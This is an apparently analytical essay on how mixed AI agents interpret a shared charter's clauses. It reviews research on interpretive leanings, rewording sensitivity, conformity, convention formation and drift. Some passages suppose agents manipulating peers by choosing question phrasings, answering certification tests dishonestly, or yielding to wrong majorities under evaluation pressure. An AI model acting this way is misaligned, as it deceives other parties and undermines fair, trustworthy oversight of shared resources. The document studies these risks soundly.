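Whether ten agents tie over the hospital's booking depends on how each agent's model was trained, what its owner's instructions say, and how the clause and the question are worded. Researchers have varied all of these, but mostly on single models, so their results are better evidence of what changes a reading than of how far apart ten mixed agents would end up.

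### What a model brings from training

He and colleagues tested whether their five judge models lean toward narrow or broad readings of a rule when nobody tells them how to read it. Each model judged the same rule and conversation without guidance, then with an instruction to read narrowly, as a textualist would, and then with one to read broadly, as a purposivist would. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, and checked which of the two the unguided verdict matched. A match with the broad reading counted as +1 and a match with the narrow one as −1, and the average was the model's leaning.

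All five models favored broad readings on average across the 56 rules, some more than others, but the preference varied a lot from rule to rule. The broad reading won outright on a rule that a reply must "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security". Most models favored the narrow reading of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism, and of another against offending any non-western cultural tradition.

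A "broad" reading here follows a rule's purpose, so it can prohibit less than a literal one. A recipe for lentil soup breaks the rule about life and liberty if the rule is read literally, because the recipe encourages neither. Read by its purpose, which is presumably to stop replies that threaten people's lives or freedom, the rule allows the recipe. The rule against toxicity allows it even when read literally. So a model that passes ordinary replies unless something is plainly wrong with them could look like a purposivist on the first rule and a textualist on the second. He and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a handful of rules is thin support for it. If it's right, knowing that an agent reads rules broadly on average would be little help in predicting how it will read the compute clause, which is a prohibition with an exception.

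A model's leaning towards a narrow or broad reading also doesn't show how often that choice changes its verdict, so a model can lean strongly on a rule where the reading rarely matters. Qwen2.5-32B barely changed its verdicts on the equality rule when given a dozen readings of it, and it was almost as steady on the toxicity rule. No pair of readings of the toxicity rule produced an average entropy above 0.041 bits, so the narrow and broad instructions could have led to different verdicts in at most 41 of 1,000 conversations. For a rule about minimising existential risks, the same upper limit was 536.

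Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state the safety rules they already follow. The models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They had not been given a written policy, so their answers reflect their training. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, each model explained when it refuses, when it complies, and whether a fictional or professional framing changes its answer. A judge model then classified the stated rules as absolute, conditional or adaptive. Under an absolute rule, the model refuses every request in the category. Under a conditional rule, it allows named exceptions, and under an adaptive rule, its response depends on both conditions and the framing of the request.

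All four models had the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories. GPT-4.1's rule was adaptive in 32 categories, while DeepSeek's was absolute in 34 and Llama's in 36. o4-mini's rule was absolute in 20, and its answer was too vague to classify in 13. If each model's answers were shuffled at random across the categories, all four would still match in two or three, so five is not much better than chance.

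The figure describes how the models talk about themselves, though, and their conduct differed less. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of 450 clearly harmful requests and DeepSeek refused 66%, although DeepSeek claimed an absolute rule almost four times as often. The sorting is also open to doubt because the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the four models under test, although Mittal chose it for being external to them.

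The audit is more convincing on how badly the models described their own behaviour. Averaged over the categories, DeepSeek's behaviour matched its stated rules in about 29% of the scored tests. o4-mini's matched in 80%, but only on the rules it could state. Founders would learn more by giving ten agents twenty cases to decide than by asking them to explain what they understand by "emergency".

Models also differ in what they consider important enough to make rules about. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had six families of models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents, with a single family playing all the delegates in each session. Z-AI's models devoted half their clauses to freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. DeepSeek and Gemini devoted about a fifth of their clauses to forbidden harms, compared with about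 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. The study tested only drafting, but it seems plausible that a model would apply the same priorities when two existing clauses conflict.

### What an owner's instructions add

In the DRIP-R returns test, Borkakoty and colleagues gave their customer-service agents one of five personas, ranging from "direct" to "very helpful". Direct agents refused refunds most often and very helpful ones least often on all four models tested. The effect was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was modest, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Because the outcome had only two values, refused or not refused, squaring V gives the share of the variation that persona accounts for, which is a little under 4%.

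A customer might notice the difference between personas, even though a Cramér's V of 0.19 sounds negligible. Across the four models, 18% of conversations ended in a refusal. If the five personas had equal numbers of conversations and evenly spaced refusal rates, the most lenient persona would have refused in about 8% of conversations and the strictest in about 28%.

The personas differed in how strictly they were told to apply the rules, as well as in manner. The direct agent was told to decide strictly according to policy, while the very helpful agent was allowed to bend small rules, make exceptions and treat edge cases leniently. So the effect partly shows that models follow instructions about strictness, which is less surprising than a friendly tone changing their legal judgement. It may still be the more relevant finding for a charter, since owners write this kind of instruction. The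 hospital may tell its agent to get the schedule out whatever it takes, and the freight company may tell its agent to defend the company's access to compute. Both instructions affect what the agent will accept as an emergency, even though neither mentions the charter.

It also isn't clear that the personas changed how the agents read the rule. An agent with permission to bend small rules may understand "unused condition" just as the strict agent does and still approve the return, so we can't tell from the refusal rates whether the agents read the rule differently or only differed in how strictly they followed it.

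The same instruction also affected models differently. When a helpful persona made refusals rarer, some models gave more refunds instead, while others passed more customers to a human. An agent moved to a new model may therefore follow a different policy in practice, even if its instructions stay exactly the same.

The customer's personality also had a tiny effect, even though the policy was the same for every customer. More anxious or more outgoing simulated customers got outcomes that favoured their own goals over the company's slightly more often (rank correlations of 0.11 and 0.08), and agreeable customers did slightly worse (−0.05).

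### What the wording adds

A policy can keep its meaning while its words change, and some judges will change their verdicts anyway. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how often this happens. Their judges read a record of what an AI agent had done, together with a safety policy, and called the conduct safe or unsafe. Another model then rewrote the policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning:

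- changing the sentence structure
- replacing words with equivalents, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"
- gathering the exceptions in a section at the front

Three people checked each rewrite on six points, including its scope, exceptions and implied level of risk, and all three had to approve it. Weng and colleagues also reran every judge on the unchanged policy and subtracted the rate at which its verdicts changed anyway, leaving the rate of change caused by the new wording.

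Averaged over the three kinds of rewrite, the remainder was 7.6% of verdicts for Gemini 3 Flash, 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, the last of which was too small to tell from chance. Moving the exceptions changed the most verdicts for every judge except Gemini, including 9.1% of DeepSeek's. For Gemini, changing the sentence structure had the largest effect, at 10.4%.

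The same could easily happen to the compute clause. Somebody might copy it into an agent's instructions as "In an emergency an agent may take a disproportionate share of the common compute budget; otherwise no agent may." This means the same as the original but puts the exception first. Weng and colleagues concede that moving an exception can make a different obligation stand out, and an agent that reads the word "emergency" first might be quicker to decide that there is one.

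Rewording also tended to change different judges' verdicts on different cases. Of the cases in which at least one of two judges changed its verdict, both changed it in fewer than one in five. An edit that kept the same meaning would therefore create disagreement over some bookings and remove it over others, and nobody could predict which from the text.

When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and practically all of those went from unsafe to safe. That is several times the effect of any rewrite that preserved the meaning, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy's content and, to a smaller degree, its layout. Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength, but their results seem to show a larger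 difference.

GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger OpenAI model, changed its verdicts no more often after harmless rewording than when rerun on the same text, which points to instability rather than a different reading of the new words. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts fell on clear cases. Taking the majority verdict of several runs should remove much of this instability. The lack of a rewording effect is encouraging, but it comes from a single large model on 200 cases. The results for the smaller judges didn't transfer well even to a second policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by harmless rewording under the first policy and the most affected under the second.

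An agent's reading of a rule may also depend on how the question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal that American judges use language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words. Judge Kevin Newsom had tried this with "landscaping", in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of a trampoline. The researchers used 138 invented insurance disputes on which 1,338 Americans had already given their opinion, and put each one to 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 in nine phrasings. One asked whether the claimant was covered, "yes or no", and another asked "no or yes". Others asked whether the claimant was not covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was, or offered lettered options in either order.

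The models often gave conflicting answers to the nine questions, even after allowing for the negatives, whereas a reader with a settled view would answer consistently. Slight changes of format could lead to "wildly different conclusions". The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's, and only for some models and phrasings. Purushothama and colleagues point out that a party with a stake in the answer could exploit this sensitivity to format. Under a charter, the hospital's agent might find out which phrasing gets the answer it wants, then ask its neighbours whether they disagree that the booking is a breach.

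Their method may exaggerate the problem for current agents. It took the probability of a model's first word as its judgement, which left no room for reasoning, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. But the effect also appears outside insurance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), the law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden found that models' readings of the US Constitution shifted with the framing of the question and when the models met counterarguments. Being moved by a good counterargument is not a defect, but it means that two agents with the same reading in the morning may have different ones by evening if only one of them has spent the day talking to the hospital's agent.

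### Tracking people's judgments and still wobbling

In other experiments, models seem to read rules much better. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) used four simple rules banning dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. Each rule came with its purpose, and the cases violated its wording, its purpose, both or neither. If the rule against shoes exists to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes violates only the wording, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet defeats only the purpose. Readers rated how far they agreed that the visitor had broken the rule on a seven-point scale.

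In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (Llama 3.2, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o) rated a set of published cases and a matched set that Nunes and colleagues wrote after the models' training had ended. The rule's text and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, on new cases as well as old. People gave slightly less weight to the text in the new cases than in the old ones, which Nunes and colleagues hadn't predicted, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Models that had only memorised published answers could not have reproduced that shift.

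A second experiment used newer and cheaper models, varied their instructions in four ways and reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated strongly with people's, with a median correlation of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.78.

Two of the newer models that Nunes and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also changed their verdicts when Weng and colleagues rearranged a policy, so better models alone don't explain the difference between the two studies' results. Both findings hold because the studies measured different things. A correlation of averages shows whether a model puts cases in roughly the same order as people do, while a flip shows that a single verdict changed between yes and no.

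Suppose a model finds a breach of the shoes rule with the following probabilities under two wordings that mean the same.

| Case | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clean bare feet | 2% | 2% |
| Filthy bare feet | 30% | 20% |
| Brand-new shoes | 55% | 45% |
| Muddy boots | 98% | 95% |

The two columns correlate at 0.99, and either would correlate well with people's answers, but the majority verdict on the new shoes differs between them. The other three verdicts stay the same because they start far from the threshold. The same agent would therefore look excellent on a test with many clear cases like the muddy boots, but unreliable on a test made up only of borderline cases like the new shoes. Most insurance disputes over "landscaping" are borderline cases, and so is the hospital's booking.

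Nunes and colleagues also found that changes to the wording of the instructions and the scale altered the ratings by more than chance, but not enough to hide the influence of text and purpose.

In the second experiment, violating a rule's wording raised the ratings more than defeating its purpose did (estimated effects of 1.75 to 2.72 for text and 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose). This seems to contradict the broad leaning that He and colleagues reported, but their rules were mostly abstract demands on a chatbot's replies. A rule like "minimize existential risks" is hard to apply literally, while "No dogs" is easy. A charter would probably contain clauses of both kinds, and the same agent could read one kind literally and the other according to its purpose.

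Nunes and colleagues also told models either that they had only 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15. People who have to wait rely more on a rule's words. A model that replies with a single number gets the same time to think either way, so the instruction should make no difference, and it made none to GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. Among the newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash relied more on the words when told to reflect, as people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave more weight to the rule's purpose. These effects appeared or disappeared with small changes to the prompt. Even so, an incidental line about urgency in two owners' instructions could push their agents in opposite directions when a rule's words and purpose conflict.

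A final experiment set recent models to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rule's words less weight as effort rose, and GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. For most of these models, more reasoning is therefore unlikely to resolve a disagreement about a simple rule.

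### What a charter's drafters could control

The wording is what the drafters can most clearly control. They could require every agent to load the charter as one fixed text, with the clauses and exceptions in the same order and nothing added. Even irrelevant additions can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues attached notes such as version numbers and remarks about a review committee to a policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest figure, but its verdicts also changed on 6.8% of identical reruns. The drafters could also fix the question, so that every agent asks in the same words whether a booking breaks the clause, whoever raises the complaint. Asking the reverse question as well would reveal verdicts that depend on the phrasing.

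These precautions only remove noise. The test with strict and lenient policies suggests that deciding how strict a clause is meant to be would help more.

A charter's drafters have little control over owners' instructions, since a hospital will not let the freight company edit its agent's instructions, or perhaps even see them. A charter could require that verdicts on other agents' conduct come from a fresh copy of the model that sees only the charter and the agreed facts. This would keep the owner's wishes out of the verdicts, if anyone could check that the owner complied. It would not help when the hospital's agent decides whether to book 30%, because the agent must then act on its owner's instructions, and they affect how it reads the clause.

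The charter's drafters can't change a model's training, and the developer can replace the model without asking them. But they can give every candidate agent the same set of cases before deciding which to admit. The cases would have to use the charter's own clauses, because a model's leaning changes from rule to rule, and GPT-5.4-mini was steady under one policy but not under another. The drafters would also need to include many borderline cases, run each one several times, and repeat the test whenever an owner switches models. An owner who wants the hospital's reading to win could still prepare an agent for the test.

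## Whether readings converge or drift when no one decides

Testing ten agents before they join a group shows how they read the charter at that point. They then apply it for months, gathering memories and seeing one another's verdicts, and nobody has the authority to settle what a clause means. Their readings may converge, diverge, or all drift in the same direction. To tell which is happening, an observer has to know whether an agent is still applying its old reading or has adopted a new one, which philosophers have found hard to determine.

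### What makes it the same reading

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents Kripke's version. Suppose a woman who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant quaddition, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should answer 5 if she wants to keep using the word the same way.

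The argument relies on the ordinary idea that meaning something by a word settles in advance which later uses are correct. Her past sums don't settle which function she meant, because they all fit both. If the list of sums were longer, the sceptic could choose a quaddition that departs from addition at a higher number. So some other fact about her must show that she meant addition.

She may have learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that instruction too. Or what she means may consist in her disposition to give the sum whenever someone asks. But she has no such disposition for numbers too large for any brain to handle, and her dispositions include her mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19, would be right by definition. A disposition also describes what she will answer, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed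 to fix what she ought to answer. Kripke rejects further candidates, such as the greater simplicity of addition and a special inner experience of meaning it. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what she means.

Kripke grants that the quaddition hypothesis is "absolutely wild", but rival hypotheses about how an agent reads a charter can be sensible. Suppose that for six months the ten agents sharing a compute budget have equal workloads. Every verdict they give on "a disproportionate share" then fits both the head-count reading and the need reading. In the seventh month the hospital's agent has three times its usual work and books 30%, and a neighbour finds no breach. We can't tell from the neighbour's record whether it changed its reading or held the need reading all along.

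A new kind of case therefore can't reveal drift by itself. An observer has to give the agent an old case again, with the same facts and the same text, and compare the results. If the agent condemned a 14% booking in nine of ten runs in March but three of ten in September, its application of the clause has probably changed, regardless of the sceptic's argument about meaning.

Language models make dispositions easier to study, because anyone with a saved copy of a model can ask it about thousands of invented bookings, which no one could do with a human judge. But if an agent's reading were only the verdicts it would give, the agent could never misapply the charter as it understands it, and an error in adding up the shares would count as a new interpretation.

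### The reply from shared practice

In the solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, people can properly say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his mistakes aren't bizarre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the same account of "green", in which a community credits a speaker with meaning green when her use of the word matches theirs often enough.

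Paul Boghossian and other critics think this solution undermines itself. Under it, there are no facts about which rule a person is following, yet speakers have a rule about when to say that Jones means addition, and there must be a difference between obeying that rule and breaking it. George Wilson takes a milder lesson from the sceptic, that facts about meaning exist but what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". Some philosophers object that this makes meaning subjective, or that the sceptic can ask the same question again.

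Wilson's picture suits a young charter fairly well. On that view, early disagreements over "disproportionate" would help settle the word's meaning rather than depart from one it already had. But if a community sets the meaning, someone has to say which community counts. If it is the ten agents, a group that drifts together from condemning 14% to allowing 20% has made no mistake, because no member differs from the rest. The drift looks like an error only by the standard of the founders, or of English speakers in general.

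The American scholars Owen Fiss and Stanley Fish disagreed about how a community constrains its readers. In a 1982 essay on objectivity in law, Fiss argued that judges can't read a text however they like because they accept "disciplining rules", such as rules about how much weight to give to history or to the words. These rules have authority because a community of judges and lawyers recognises them. Fish replied in *Fish v. Fiss* that the rules are themselves texts that need interpreting. He gives the example of a basketball coach who tells a rookie to take only good shots. The rookie asks what a good shot is, but any list the coach supplies will have exceptions. Experienced players don't need the list because their training lets them see some shots as good. Fish thinks judges are likewise constrained by what they have learned to notice before they begin to interpret.

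People often accuse Fish of relativism. In the Philosophy Now interview *Stanley Fish*, he answers that members of an interpretive community become relativists only when someone asks them philosophical questions, which seldom happens outside a seminar.

If Fiss is right, ten agents from different builders could become one community by accepting the same rules for reading, but if Fish is right, those rules would do little for agents whose training had not already given them similar habits. Models learn from much of the same text, which may make them one community for many purposes. But the returns-policy test showed that an agent's developer is a poor guide to which other agents belong to its community.

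### Agreement as a coordination problem

Agents may also come to agree because disagreement leaves them worse off. Suppose the hospital's agent wants "emergency" to include problems that develop slowly, such as an overdue schedule, and the freight company's agent wants it to cover only sudden danger. Each prefers its own reading, but both would rather agree on one than argue over every booking. In each cell of the table, the first number is the hospital agent's payoff and the second is the freight agent's.

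| | Freight agent includes slow emergencies | Freight agent requires sudden danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital agent includes slow emergencies** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Hospital agent requires sudden danger** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Both cells in which the readings match are equilibria. If both agents include slow emergencies, the freight agent gets 2 and would get 0 by switching, so it stays, although it would prefer that both switch. The same holds for the hospital's agent in the other cell. The payoffs don't determine which of the two equilibria the agents will reach.

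In another equilibrium, both agents choose at random. Each picks its own preferred reading with probability 0.6, which leaves the other indifferent between the two readings. They then match only 48% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 an agent gets when both adopt the other's preferred reading. If both followed the result of a coin toss they could both see, each would average 2.5. A ruling that both treat as settled would work the same way.

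Without a coin or a ruling, each agent needs some reason to expect the other to make the same choice. An option can provide that reason by standing out, and the economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. The literal reading of a rule is a likely focal point because both agents can see the words. The freight agent may not know how the hospital's agent weighs patients against parcels, but it can make a decent guess at what "emergency" means to most English speakers. If the word means sudden danger to them, the hospital's agent doesn't get the reading it wanted but still gains by going along, since 2 is more than 1.2.

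People seem to converge somewhat on a rule's literal meaning when they have to agree without talking. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys in 15 countries and a two-player game, with 5,794 participants in all. Participants tended to follow a rule's letter more than its spirit when they judged who had broken it. This tendency was stronger among legal experts. It also varied widely between countries, because moral opinions of the act influenced some populations' verdicts more than others'. In the game, players had an incentive to give the same verdict as a partner they couldn't talk to, and this pushed them further towards the literal meaning. Hannikainen and colleagues conclude that members of a community with mixed moral views can identify and coordinate on the literal meaning.

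Ten agents with ten owners are that kind of community, so the result is encouraging for a charter. But a reading can only serve as a focal point if it stands out from the alternatives. "Emergency" has a fairly clear everyday sense, while the literal meaning of "disproportionate" doesn't specify what shares should be proportionate to. Agents might still settle on equal shares, because a list of ten names makes 10% an obvious number even though the clause doesn't mention it.

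The zeros in the table matter even more. They hold only if disagreement hurts both sides, as it would if a scheduler froze every disputed booking. If the hospital's agent can book 30% however the others read the charter, it gets its 3 anyway and has no reason to change its reading. A shared charter puts little pressure on an agent to agree with the others if it can act without them.

### One treaty, many courts

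Countries face a similar problem under the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), a 1980 treaty that more than ninety states have joined. No international court has final authority over its meaning. National courts apply it, and their judges trained in domestic law. Under Article 7, they are to consider the treaty's international character and the need to apply it uniformly.

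Lawyers use the term "homeward trend" for judges' habit of reading the treaty through their own law. Under Article 39, for example, a buyer must complain about defective goods within a "reasonable time". German commercial law requires merchants to complain without delay, and German courts at first counted the treaty's reasonable time in days. In *Delchi Carrier v. Rotorex* (1995), an American appeals court said that decisions on the US commercial code could inform its reading of the treaty where the two texts used similar language.

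Other decisions went against the trend. In a 1995 case about New Zealand mussels, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated about a month as a generous allowance for complaints, which was much closer to practice in more lenient countries. In *MCC-Marble v. Ceramica Nuova d'Agostino* (1998), a different American appeals court refused to apply the domestic rule that excludes evidence of oral negotiations when there is a written contract, because the treaty requires courts to consider the negotiations. A year later, a federal court in Louisiana upheld an arbitration award that relied on the German mussels ruling.

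A few cases can't show whether courts in ninety countries are converging or drifting apart overall, but they suggest that the courts that moved closer did so by reading the treaty on its own terms or by reading one another's judgments. Agents under a charter could exchange verdicts in seconds, so the same process might run much faster if they use one another's verdicts the way courts use one another's judgments.

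### How conventions form among models

The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to recurring coordination problems. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) relates that analysis to naming games, which researchers use to watch conventions form. In these games, agents repeatedly meet in pairs and choose a name for something, and nobody tells the group which name to use.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), populations of six language models had settled on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention. A standard mathematical model of the game takes a median of 2,076 interactions. For the five models with full records, the agents matched in all of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. When the researchers gave each agent the list in its own random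 order, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions and still settled on the same name as before. The agents hardly negotiated. They agreed because they were copies of one model with one preference, which the list order only made easier to see.

The same study tested whether a few agents that keep using another name can overturn a convention. A minority of 20% was enough for two models, and five needed 30% or more. For two others, no minority tested overturned the convention. Depending on the model, two or three such agents out of ten might therefore change a reading that the rest had settled on.

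A charter binds agents that run on different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested populations that mixed models. Each population had 24 agents, eight on each of three models from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The labels they used were meaningless strings of letters, and each agent remembered the last 20 it had heard. At the start, the researchers filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, so agents on different models began in disagreement. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models took part, the larger one's label won in 67% to 83% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

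Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model repeats the majority view in its own memory. A model that does so strongly keeps using its old label even as it encounters others, so its label gains more agents than it loses. They estimated this strength at 3.44 for the largest Gemma model and 2.52 for the smallest. In their equations, a label spreads when its model's strength multiplied by the label's current share is above the population's average. In a population of just these two models, the larger one's label should therefore gain ground from any share above 2.52 / (3.44 + 2.52), or about 42%. Chance still decides some trials, and 78% of the three-way Gemma populations ended on the largest model's label.

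If verdicts on compute bookings spread like labels, owners who pay for bigger models would have more say over what the charter means, even though no one decided that they should. The analogy is loose, because a label has no meaning and nobody gains or loses by it, whereas the hospital's agent has a reason to resist. The advantage also disappeared when Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families. The models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, too close to chance to identify a leader.

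### Giving way to the majority

A vague clause gives agents room to disagree, and an agent that sees seven verdicts against its own may give way. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested how often 12 open-weight models did this on questions with one correct answer. Each model answered after seeing seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group labels, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another.

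Even meaningless group labels had an effect. The rate fell to 4.2% when the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the others to "Group Green". It was 6.9% when the seven others were presented as GPT models and the model under test was from a different family. Adding an outsider who gave the right answer didn't help, and models then followed their own group's wrong majority 21.4% of the time. Among ten agents from three developers, this pressure could produce agreement within each family and resistance between families. The effects are only a few percentage points, though. When the models reasoned before answering, the basic rate halved to 6.7% and most of the differences between groups became too small to detect.

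Vague clauses may produce more conformity than those questions did. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, readily when the group's answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far away. Ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five. An agent that considers 15% the limit would thus be easy to move to 18% and hard to move to 40%, but according to the study, a series of small, plausible steps could move it far from 15%.

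In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), five of six models conformed more when they were told that the vote's result would feed into a later performance evaluation. A charter group that scores its members on how well they cooperate might get more agreement just because of the scoring.

An agent can give way to others without changing its reading. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of four models after other agents had contradicted the models' starting premise. The rate of giving in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama. Models that gave in could still represent the original premise, though only faintly in Llama, and the paper presents the comparison between models as an observation rather than a finding. In a compute dispute, the freight agent might vote with the majority on the hospital's booking, then return to its own reading at the next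 booking. So matching verdicts are weaker evidence of convergence when the agents can see one another's votes.

### Drift

The closest thing to a long record of agents talking to each other comes from MoltBook, a forum whose more than 170,000 registered members are all AI agents. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) tracked how its vocabulary changed over the forum's first eight weeks. They represented each word as a vector based on the words that appear around it, then measured how far the vector moved from week to week. The average distance was 0.226 on MoltBook and 0.120 on a matched set of Reddit forums. For example, "Moltspay", a word for a payment system, stayed popular while the words most closely associated with it changed from payment terms to unrelated programming tools.

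Lin and colleagues also checked whether how far a word moved in one week predicted how far it moved in the next. On Reddit it did, with an average correlation of 0.31. On MoltBook the correlation was 0.17, and shuffling the order of the weeks produced similar values. They suggest that conversations change human speakers' habits but don't change a deployed model's weights, so the model's usage each week is a fresh sample, independent of earlier weeks.

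The gap may be partly due to the forum being new. A human forum about programming with AI had a correlation of 0.08 in its first eight weeks, lower than MoltBook's, although that value did stand out from shuffled data. Topics and membership on a new forum also change from week to week, which changes the words members use.

A charter clause differs from a word on a forum because each agent can reload the clause's exact text for every case. If the model, its instructions and its memory also stay fixed, an agent's verdicts may vary from run to run, but they won't drift, because nothing carries over between cases. For the same reason, the group can't build up a settled practice. Drift becomes possible when agents remember past disputes, owners revise the agents' instructions or a developer replaces a model. Replacing a model would probably cause a sudden jump.

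*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how readings can drift through shared records, which it calls shared-understanding drift. Agents adapt to one another's conventions until their common vocabulary no longer matches the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. For example, a compute log might describe a 12% booking as ordinary. A week later, an agent consults the log and approves 14% because it is close to ordinary, and the log records that too. After a few months, 20% looks normal to every agent that relies on the log. Giving the 12% and 20% cases to fresh copies of the agents, without the log, would show how far the group had moved.

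### Certifying the words that agents share

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether agents apply a term consistently with each other before anyone relies on it. Two agents look at the same sample of events and answer for each one that the term applies, that it doesn't, or neither. A public ledger stores the answers. The procedure counts how often the agents contradicted each other on events where both gave a definite answer, then computes an upper limit on the true contradiction rate at a chosen confidence level. A term is certified for the shared vocabulary if this limit is below a set threshold and both agents gave definite answers on enough of the same events. The agents use only certified terms for decisions that require agreement.

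Using the upper limit prevents a term from passing on too few comparisons. With a threshold of 6% and 95% confidence, a term needs at least 43 comparisons to pass, even if the two agents never contradict each other.

Schoenegger and colleagues tried the method on two copies of a small Qwen model, which they had trained on differently labelled examples so that the copies would disagree about content moderation. Of six terms, "benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Disagreement on new events fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with the two that passed. The test used only 50 new events, so two terms allow at most 100 comparisons, and 2.6% is at most two contradictions. The two remaining terms are also a poor vocabulary for moderation because they leave out "harmful".

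In simulations with artificial agents, the method kept disagreement near 2% however far the agents' meanings had diverged, mostly by discarding terms. When the agents' policies were unrelated, it certified no terms in 95 of 100 runs. Schoenegger and colleagues also simulated drift by changing one agent's use of a term. Disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6% without retesting, while regular retesting removed the term and brought the rate back to about 2%. Some discarded terms could return if one agent adopted the other's usage, and the researchers propose deferring to whichever agent has given more definite verdicts on the term. They call this a sketch, and under a charter it would reward an agent for ruling often.

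For ten agents, a term would have to pass between all 45 pairs. The method also assumes that agents answer honestly during the test, which an owner with a stake in "emergency" might not want. The result also depends heavily on which events are tested. If the sample contains only tiny bookings and 95% bookings, "disproportionate" will pass easily, and the certificate won't show whether the agents agree about the hospital's 30%. Even with good events, founders can't drop a word from a clause because it failed. It would be useful to learn that the agents don't share a meaning for "disproportionate", but the founders would still have a clause that contains it.

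### Agreement that isn't success

Ten agents that agree may all have the same bias. If each leaned 70–30 towards one reading and decided independently, they would be unanimous for it only about 3% of the time. Regular unanimity on hard cases therefore suggests that the agents are copying one another or share a strong default, like the models that kept choosing the same name. A group can also develop a bias that its members lack, which admission tests on single agents would miss. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), from the team behind a 2025 experiment on conventions, stresses that populations of agents with no preference when tested alone came to favour one option through interaction and memory, to a degree that depended on the model.

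Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to convergence for another reason. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people normally settle such questions. They apply this idea to the five judge models that split over Anthropic's principles. He et al. treated the disagreement as a fault to reduce, but Gur-Arieh et al. see it as a sign that a phrase like "humanity's benefit" delegates a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. They think agreement among all five models might have been more troubling, because the choice would still have been there but would have been harder to notice.

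They also worry that early readings will become fixed defaults, and about words that hold a coalition together because its members can read them differently. Founders who agreed on "disproportionate" as a compromise are one example. If all ten agents settled on head count as the measure in the first month, they would have decided the question against half the founders without any debate.

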